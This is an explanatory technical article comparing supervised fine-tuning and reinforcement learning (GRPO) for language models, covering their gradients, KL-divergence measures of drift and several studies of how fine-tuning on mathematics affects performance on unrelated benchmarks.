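# Why supervised fine-tuning erodes a language model's general abilities and reinforcement learning largely preserves them

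## How the two training methods change a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Pre-training on a very large amount of text sets the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further, on much less material, for some purpose such as solving mathematics problems.

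In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. In the form of reinforcement learning (RL) discussed here, the model writes its own answers, and a reward, usually for a correct final answer, determines how the weights change. SFT on another model's solutions often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks, while RL on the same problems mostly does not. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this difference, most of them based on details of how the two methods update the weights.

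### Copying a teacher's solutions

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers the prompt $x$ with the text $y$. The model works one token at a time, so this is a product over the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of the answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

(The letter stands for "policy", the RL term for a rule that picks actions. Here the action is the next token.) SFT takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with finished answers and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

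$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which reaches zero only if the model gives every token of every answer probability 1. Pre-training uses the same loss, as *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes, so what sets SFT apart from pre-training is the data. In most of the relevant experiments the data are teacher traces: full worked solutions, intermediate steps included, that another and usually stronger model wrote.

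It helps to look at what one token of a trace does. The last layer of the network produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities by $\pi(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the trace continues with the token $y_t$, a step of training pushes the logit of each token $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

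where the first term is 1 for the trace's token and 0 for all others. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, derive the SFT gradient in this token-by-token form: the target goes up and everything else in the vocabulary goes down. The sizes of the pushes matter as much as their signs. A target that already has probability 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02, and a target with probability 0.01 gets 0.99. Among the other tokens, the largest downward push falls on whichever one the model was most likely to write.

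### Rewarding a model's own answers

RL needs prompts and a way to grade answers, but no worked solutions. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the model's reward, which a fixed rule computes. For mathematics, the rule compares the final answer, which must appear in a set place such as a box, with the known solution. For programming, it runs the code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight covers the format of the answer, and neither reward grades the reasoning that leads to it.

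The algorithm behind that model, and behind most of the comparisons between SFT and RL, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. (The reward there still came from a separate trained model and not from a rule.) For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers from the current model and collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, the number by which the update will weight it:

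$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 12 answers in a group are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 4 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more when correct answers are rare. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and if all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. *NGRPO* (2025) points out that the prompt then provides no reward signal.

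The average reward serves as the baseline, the level above which an answer counts as good. Older algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network of about the same size to estimate it. GRPO saves that expense. Its full objective gives token $t$ of answer $i$ the value

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\!\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t};\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\big).$$

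Write $\bar\ell$ for the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers. Training tries to raise

$$\bar\ell - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. It differs from 1 only if the developers make several updates from one batch of samples, and the clipping removes the incentive to push it much further once it leaves the range around 1. The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model (KL is defined in the section on terms below). This penalty did not preserve old abilities by tying DeepSeek-R1-Zero to its starting point, because its coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *RL's Razor*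 (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) leaves the penalty out of its comparison.

### The two gradients side by side

Without the clipping and the penalty, the two updates look much alike. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, write them as a pair, here with "teacher" for the source of the SFT answers:

$$g_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

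$$g_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ raises the probability of the answer $y$ fastest. Both methods add up such directions. Their formulas differ in where $y$ comes from and in the factor $A$, which leads to four differences in practice.

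Start with who wrote the answers. RL trains on-policy, on answers sampled from the model in its current state. SFT on teacher traces trains off-policy, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) stresses that this holds even when the traces are synthetic or come from an earlier version of the same model, since the model under training still did not produce them. The source of an answer also fixes the contexts in which learning happens. SFT trains a model to continue half-finished solutions by the teacher, and these may be places that the model would never reach by itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company, compares this to watching a grandmaster play: the moves are excellent, but they occur in positions that a novice seldom gets into. RL has the opposite limitation. It can strengthen an answer only if the model happens to write it. (On-policy is also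 a matter of degree. DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote them.)

The two methods also treat wrong answers differently. In RL, a wrong answer normally has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable. SFT can't single out wrong answers this way because its dataset contains only answers to imitate. It also lowers the probability of other answers, as the token-level formula shows, but the size of the change depends on how probable they are, regardless of whether they are right.

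The two methods also weight answers differently. *DeepSeekMath* calls the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the gradient coefficient. In SFT it is always 1. In GRPO it is the advantage plus a small term from the penalty, so it depends on how well the model is currently doing on that prompt. The size of an SFT update still depends on what the model has learned, because the gradient that the coefficient multiplies shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. Mastered material therefore moves the weights very little, and tokens to which the model assigns low probability dominate the update. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises SFT for giving a mastered problem the same coefficient as one the model cannot solve at all, which is true of the coefficient but a little misleading about the update.

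Finally, the methods differ in how much feedback each token gets. In SFT, a trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 separate targets. In GRPO with a reward for the final answer, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistake. Thinking Machines describe the SFT signal as dense and the RL signal as sparse. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is.

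Some methods mix features of supervised fine-tuning and RL, which lets researchers test the differences one at a time. *DeepSeekMath* describes online rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own answers with a coefficient of 1 for correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. This method keeps RL's on-policy data but drops its negative weights. In on-policy distillation, the subject of the Thinking Machines post, the model also writes the answers, but a teacher model scores every token, which makes the signal dense.

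### One prompt, three answers

A small example shows how the two updates can change a model in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, and each complete answer is a single choice with its own logit. Answer A is correct and in the model's own style, B is wrong, and C is correct and in the teacher's style.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | SFT push on the logit (target C) | Expected RL push on the logit |
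|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, own style | 0.70 | 1 | −0.70 | +0.203 |
| B: wrong | 0.29 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.206 |
| C: correct, teacher's style | 0.01 | 1 | +0.99 | +0.003 |

The values in the SFT column come from the formula above, with C as the target. For RL, the average reward is 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 and a wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.71 = −0.71. The push on each logit, averaged over the answers the model might sample, is the answer's probability times its advantage: 0.70 × 0.29 for A, 0.29 × (−0.71) for B and 0.01 × 0.29 for C. This calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales all three pushes equally.

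SFT pushes down the model's own correct answer, A, harder than it pushes down the wrong one, while RL pushes A up. A single step of size 1 along the SFT column changes the probabilities to 0.59 for A, 0.37 for the wrong answer and 0.05 for C. The wrong answer gains because A lost more, and the chance of a correct answer drops from 0.71 to 0.63. Further steps reverse the drop as C becomes the most likely answer. The same step along the RL column gives 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, which raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.79.

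RL barely raises the probability of C in this example, although C earns the full reward, because the model rarely writes it. A group of 16 samples contains a C only about 15% of the time. If C were the better way to reason and A were a shortcut that fails on harder problems, SFT would teach the model C quickly, while RL might take a very long time to find it.

The clash also depends on the target rather than the SFT loss itself. If the teacher had written A, the SFT pushes would be +0.30, −0.29 and −0.01, almost exactly parallel to the RL column. In a real model, the logits all come from the same weights, so a push on the answers to one prompt also shifts the answers to other prompts, including prompts unrelated to the training task.

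### Terms for measuring the change

Forgetting here means a drop in scores, relative to the base model, on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and it has often had plenty of other training already. The term covers any internal cause. The scores would look the same whether the model had lost an ability for good or still had it but no longer used it when the prompt called for it.

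The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a base model $\pi_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\pi$, it comes in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Shenfeld and colleagues call the left-hand one forward and the right-hand one reverse. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers and becomes large when the fine-tuned model has nearly abandoned something that the base model often wrote. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers and becomes large when it often writes things that the base model hardly ever did. Both are zero if the distributions are identical. Take the three answers again and imagine two fine-tuned models that are each correct 98% of the time. One has probabilities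 of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 for A, B and C, and lies at a forward KL of 0.55 and a reverse KL of 0.26 from the base model. The other has switched to the teacher's style, with 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, and lies at 2.58 and 4.03. Equal accuracy can therefore go with very different distances. (For a real model nobody can sum over all possible answers, so researchers estimate these quantities from samples.)

To describe changes inside the network, researchers often start with the weight update, the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and before. Most weights sit in large matrices, and singular value decomposition (SVD) takes such a matrix $W$ apart into simple pieces:

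$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i \ge 0$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, the matrix stretches an input of length 1 along the first direction to length 10 and shrinks one along the second to length 0.1. The directions with the largest singular values are called the principal directions. Two weight updates of the same total size can differ greatly in how much they disturb these directions.

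Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text, so they change from one text to the next while the weights stay fixed. The activations at a given layer and token position form a vector, and a feature is a direction in that vector space that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the text being in French or a calculation having just gone wrong. Researchers usually find features with automated tools and then label them by looking at the texts on which they are active, so a label may not always fit. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. These components include attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. To check whether a head belongs to a circuit, researchers typically switch it off or alter its output and see whether the behaviour changes.

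Proposed explanations of forgetting address all of these levels, and they may describe steps in a single chain. In such a chain, a teacher trace contains tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability. These tokens produce large gradients, which add up to a large weight update. The update disturbs features or heads that other tasks depend on, and scores on those tasks fall. KL divergence and the number of altered features could then be measures of the same event, and evidence for one explanation would not count against the other. Other proposals conflict. If training on its own answers is enough to protect a model, then RL's resistance to forgetting does not depend on lowering the probability of wrong answers.

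## One model trained on the same mathematics problems in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same 14-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT and the other with RL. The model's average score on four non-reasoning tasks was 45.7 before this training, 21.1 after SFT and 53.2 after RL. Later studies have rerun and disputed this comparison.

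### The audit of released models

The experiment grew out of a survey. Huan and colleagues took more than 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and ran them on twelve benchmarks in three groups:

- **Mathematics:** MATH500, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (healthcare exams).
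- **Non-reasoning:** CoQA (questions about a passage, in conversation), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), HaluEval (spotting made-up content) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. Write $s_b$ for the base model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s'_b$ for the fine-tuned model's score. For each group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks, they first average the relative gains:

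$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1\right)$$

The index then divides the gain in one of the other two groups by the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means the model gained half as much, in relative terms, as it did in mathematics. A negative index means it got worse while its mathematics improved.

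On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the audit had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. Neither model size nor model family separated the models as cleanly, so Huan and colleagues concluded that the training method mattered most.

The audit's evidence looks weaker in the raw scores. Its index uses relative gains, which become very large when the base score is close to zero. The highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, belongs to a small RL model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, which went from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval. Its scores on the other two tasks fell, and so did its average over all four. Dividing by the mathematics gain also distorts comparisons. DAPO-Qwen-32B (RL) and LIMO-32B (SFT) have almost the same index, −6.8 and −6.7, but the RL model lost 14.4 points on average and the SFT model only 3.3. The RL model's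 loss looks small because it is divided by an enormous relative gain in mathematics.

The models' different starting points also confound the comparison. All the RL models began as plain pre-trained models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as "instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions and which therefore had more of that ability to lose. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B (SFT) fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B (RL) rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The audit counts the first as forgetting and the second as transfer, although the two models ended up within a point of each other.

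One pair in the audit avoids this problem. General-Reasoner is an RL model that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on questions from many subjects, including chemistry and business. Huan and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions for its 232,000 training examples and fine-tuned the same base model on them. On the non-reasoning tasks, the base model averaged 45.7, the RL version 45.9 and the SFT version 23.3, so broader training data evidently did not protect the SFT model. The published transfer indices, −56.6 for SFT and +38.9 for RL, don't follow from the published scores, which give −67.4 and −6.5. With the recalculated indices, RL still does better than SFT but no longer shows positive transfer.

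### The controlled comparison

For their own experiment, Huan and colleagues also used Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet gone through instruction training. They collected about 47,000 mathematics problems, had the larger Qwen3-32B write full solutions, and kept only those with a correct final answer. They did this once with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, so that it wrote a long exploratory passage with checks and false starts before the answer, and once with the mode off, so that it went straight to a solution. They trained one SFT model on each set of solutions. They trained the RL model using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective explicitly held it near the base model.

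Both methods went over the problems about one and a half times, but they trained on different amounts of text. RL ran for 140 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.15 million answers, while SFT reused a fixed set of traces. SFT's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was also 50 times higher. These differences could matter. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT matches RL on general reasoning tasks when it trains on as many sampled answers. Gentler SFT settings can also shrink the gap.

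The averages below come from the individual benchmark scores.

| Task group | Base model | SFT, thinking traces | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

SFT on thinking traces and RL improved mathematics by similar amounts, so a larger gain in mathematics does not explain why the SFT model did worse on other tasks. Both models also improved at other kinds of reasoning. Huan and colleagues report an RL average of 60.0 for those reasoning tasks, but the four individual scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0. This reduces RL's lead over SFT with thinking traces from 14.7 points to 5.7, and most of that lead comes from programming, where RL scored 40.6 and SFT 21.9. The printed indices for this group are also wrong. They are 79.6 for RL and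 68.6 for SFT, but the formula gives 83.9 for RL and 85.7 for SFT. The large difference between the methods is on the non-reasoning tasks.

Even there the index can mislead, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. SFT without thinking traces has an index of −250.2 and SFT with them has −41.2, although the model trained without traces lost fewer points (16.6 against 24.5). Its index is lower because it gained very little in mathematics.

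### Three measures of how far the models moved

Huan and colleagues then looked for traces of the difference inside the models and in their outputs. They first used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They gave the same inputs to a model before and after fine-tuning and found the two leading directions of the activations at each layer. (These are different from the principal directions of a weight matrix.) They averaged the positions along those two directions within each layer, then across layers, and measured how far the resulting point had moved. On mathematics inputs, it moved by 8.5 for the RL model, 19.2 for SFT with thinking traces and 21.4 for SFT without them. On other reasoning tasks, the shifts were 3.5, 6.7 and 10.9, respectively.

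The second measure was the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and those of the base model. On MATH-500 it was 0.372 for SFT without thinking traces and 0.084 for RL. On IFEval it was 0.283 for SFT and 0.019 for RL. RL's divergence on IFEval was less than a quarter of its divergence on MATH-500, so most of the change was limited to the kind of problem that the model had trained on. For SFT the ratio was about three quarters. This SFT model gained fewer than 5 points in mathematics, so it moved further from the base model than the RL model did but improved much less at mathematics.

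The third measure is how far each token shifts in rank. The fine-tuned model writes an answer, and the base model ranks every token in its vocabulary at each position of that answer. If the fine-tuned model's first choice is the base model's fourth, the token has shifted by three ranks. Because the fine-tuned model writes the text, this measure resembles reverse KL more than forward KL. The average shift was 0.98 ranks for RL and 10.6 for SFT without thinking traces.

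In one example of these shifts, the prompt asks for an email telling the user's boss that the user is quitting, with the title in double angle brackets, and the model must first repeat the request word for word. The RL model repeats the request and writes an ordinary, polite resignation, although in the published text the title has no angle brackets and the model also repeats a sentence that the prompt told it to leave out. The SFT model starts planning the email, keeps reconsidering what exactly to repeat, and stops after more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive text without having written the email. Huan and colleagues count 14 shifted tokens for RL and 158 for SFT. Many of the 158 are words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a teacher's mathematics trace but have no use in a resignation.

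The counts of 14 and 158 shifted tokens exaggerate the difference, because the SFT answer is more than ten times as long as the RL answer. If the counts cover the whole answers, roughly one token in twenty shifted in each. The average rank shifts are better evidence, since they do not grow just because an answer is longer.

### Where activation drift fails as an explanation

Huan and colleagues conclude from the three measures together that RL preserves general abilities because it leaves the model's representations and outputs mostly unchanged, while SFT disturbs them. The activation shifts on non-reasoning inputs, where the forgetting happened, do not fit this explanation. The table also includes Alibaba's released Qwen3-14B, which went through its own full course of training from the same base model.

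| Model | Activation shift on non-reasoning inputs | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT, thinking traces | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no thinking | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-14B as released, thinking off | 129.8 | 70.1 |

SFT with thinking traces and RL moved almost equally far, but their scores differ by 32 points. SFT without thinking traces moved three times as far as SFT with them and scored higher. The released model moved furthest and has the best score.

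The audit includes an even more closely matched pair of SFT models, S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and shifted by 7.5 on non-reasoning inputs, but one lost 17.0 points there and the other lost 3.3. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RL model that lost 14.4 points, shifted by only 1.1.

This is less surprising given what the measure leaves out. It reduces thousands of dimensions to two and averages over inputs and layers, so it misses changes that cancel out or lie in other directions. It also measures only how far the activations moved, which doesn't show whether the change helped or hurt. Learning to follow instructions changes a model's activations too. Drift of this kind can't fully explain forgetting, though a finer measure of activations might explain more.

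### How much of the drop is a matter of format

Some of the scores are so low that a loss of knowledge cannot easily explain them. Each HaluEval question has two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed blindly would get about half right. The base model scored 35.7, and the model trained by SFT with thinking traces scored 2.3. Scores that far below chance most likely mean that the models gave answers the grading program didn't recognise.

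The CoQA gain is suspicious for a similar reason. The base model scored only 10.0, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model with instruction training, scored 9.4. RL on mathematics alone raised the base model's score to 28.2. It is more likely that the model learned to give a definite answer and stop than that solving equations taught it to read passages. CoQA supplies 88% of RL's positive non-reasoning index, which drops from 29.3 to 4.6 without it. RL preserved the model's general abilities in this experiment, but there is little sign that it improved them.

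The released Qwen3-14B offers a useful check, because its users can turn thinking on and off without changing any weights.

| Task | Base model | SFT, thinking traces | SFT, no thinking | RL | Released model, thinking on | Released model, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 42.9 | 90.5 |
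| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 | 5.5 | 70.7 |

With thinking turned on, the released model scores 65 points lower on HaluEval and 48 points lower on IFEval. These drops aren't forgetting, because the model is the same in both modes. After SFT with thinking traces, the model scores within about 3 points of the released model in thinking mode on three of the four tasks. Much of its apparent forgetting could therefore come from a tendency to think at length where the test expects a short answer.

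But the habit doesn't explain everything. On MC-TACO the SFT model is 28 points below the released model in thinking mode. And SFT without thinking traces also collapsed on IFEval and HaluEval, although its teacher's solutions contained no thinking passages to imitate. It may have picked up some other habit from mathematics solutions, or it may really have lost something. (For a user who wanted a resignation email, the distinction matters little. Deciding whether the ability is still there takes other kinds of test.)

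### Reruns from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reproduced the collapse after SFT by training Qwen3-14B-Base again on the problems and teacher solutions from the original study. On the same four non-reasoning tasks, the average score was 41.0 for the base model, 22.6 after SFT and 51.5 after RL. The gap between the two methods was 29 points, close to the 32 in the original study. The gap was wider, at about 46 points, for Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already had instruction training and started with a higher average. It scored 64.8 before the new training, 23.2 after SFT and 68.8 after RL.

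The RL result is weaker in this rerun. After RL, Qwen's score fell from 66.2 to 59.6 on IFEval and from 35.8 to 29.1 on HaluEval. Its average rose only because its CoQA score jumped from 11.8 to 53.6. Without CoQA, the average is 50.7 both before and after RL. The SFT model also learned more mathematics than the RL model this time, scoring 63.0 on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1, whereas RL was slightly ahead in the original study. RL's advantage in the rerun may therefore come partly from changing the model less overall.

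Cheng and colleagues also scored two of the tasks, MC-TACO and HeadQA, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed candidate answers. The model writes nothing, so the format of its answer can't affect the score. Under SFT, Qwen's score rose from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO and barely changed on HeadQA (36.1 to 36.4), but it fell to 0.0 on HaluEval, where the same model had to write its answer. This supports the format explanation for Qwen, although the MC-TACO result conflicts with the drop that Huan and colleagues found. Gemma lost 9 points on MC-TACO and 5 on HeadQA under SFT, far less than its fall from 61.2 to 0.0 on HaluEval.

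Longer training gave a different result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 thinking traces from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, but with a different set of problems. After one pass over the data, they saw the familiar pattern of much better mathematics and a lower IFEval score than the base model's. They had removed the thinking passages before grading IFEval, so grading those passages can't explain the drop. After eight passes, the IFEval score was 68.9, above the base model's 64.2, and HaluEval had risen from 54.7 to 72.8.

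Answers grew much longer early in training, when scores were at their worst, and shortened as scores recovered. The SFT model that never finished its resignation email had made only about one and a half passes over its training data, so its scores may have been near their lowest. Recovery is not guaranteed, however. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed little or no benefit even late in training, and the larger models complied with harmful requests more often after SFT on thinking traces. When Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed.

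The results for RL are also less uniform than the first audit suggested. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing RL models and trained new ones on single domains. They found that the gains carry over inconsistently to other domains and can vanish on tasks that need a different pattern of reasoning.

The original study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, has also changed its emphasis. The 2025 version attributed the difference to the use of RL rather than SFT. The version for the 2026 ICML conference adds further experiments and identifies on-policy fine-tuning as the key mechanism, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

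## Distance from the base model as a predictor of forgetting

Huan and colleagues found that SFT moved a model's token probabilities further from the base model's than RL did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the size of this shift on the new task determines how much a model forgets, whichever method produced it. On this account, RL causes less forgetting because, among the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the base model.

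### Models that learned equally well

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to outside software). For the worked solutions that SFT needed in mathematics, they had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to 16 times and kept one attempt with the right final answer, which covered 96% of the problems. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same way for chemistry. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

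A fourth experiment used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. The researchers trained it to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

Gentler training causes less forgetting but also less learning, so comparing one SFT model with one RL model would be misleading. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones. The best compromises form a Pareto frontier, a curve along which a model can only do better on the new task by doing worse on the old ones. Comparing the SFT and RL frontiers at the same new-task score answers the objection that one method was simply trained harder. The SFT and RL learning rates also overlapped, unlike those in the study by Huan and colleagues. The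 published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so the search favoured SFT if anything.

As models trained with RL improved at the new task, their scores on old tasks stayed nearly flat, while those of models trained with SFT fell. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at modest new-task scores but lost them quickly at higher ones. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

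### One curve for every method

The proposed law is that forgetting depends on a single quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. This is the forward KL on those prompts. The old tasks don't appear in it at all, which is surprising but also useful. Nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning, but developers can track this number while they train.

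To test the law properly, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of completed training runs, which would take too much compute with language models. They instead used a three-layer network that classifies small images. They first trained it on 500 images of clothing and 500 of handwritten digits. For digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The task therefore has many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

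The RL version rewarded the model for answering with the right parity. One SFT version trained it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used labels chosen at random, 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training. The methods caused different amounts of forgetting at the same new-task accuracy, but when forgetting was plotted against forward KL, they all fell on one curve. A quadratic fit to that curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$).

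Another experiment varied the distance directly by changing the SFT labels. Suppose the base network sees a 4, for which any even digit is a correct answer, and gives each even digit a probability of 15% and each odd digit 5%. The closest distribution that is always correct, called the oracle, gives each even digit 20% and each odd digit 0%. The first SFT version instead trained the network to answer 0 every time. When the labels were drawn from the oracle, SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL to within noise. The SFT loss was the same throughout, so the labels must have made the difference.

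This is better evidence than the curve, but both experiments used the digit network. For language models, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tried SFT on answers that GRPO had produced during its training. The resulting model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more.

The fit was also looser for the language models in *RL's Razor*, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. That is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't show whether the scatter comes from noise or a missing variable.

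### Predictors that did worse

They fitted the same kind of curve to other quantities from the digit experiment.

| Quantity | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
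| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The L1 weight change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of the update. Fisher weighting counts a change more heavily if the network's outputs on old-task inputs are sensitive to that weight, but it still predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence measured on the new task. Some networks changed a lot in their weights without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes.

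Earlier work had suggested that RL changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the number format. Their models used bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so rounding erases small updates. When they repeated the training in the finer float32 format, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. The rank of the weight change (the number of independent directions it contains) could not predict forgetting either, because it was full for every algorithm.

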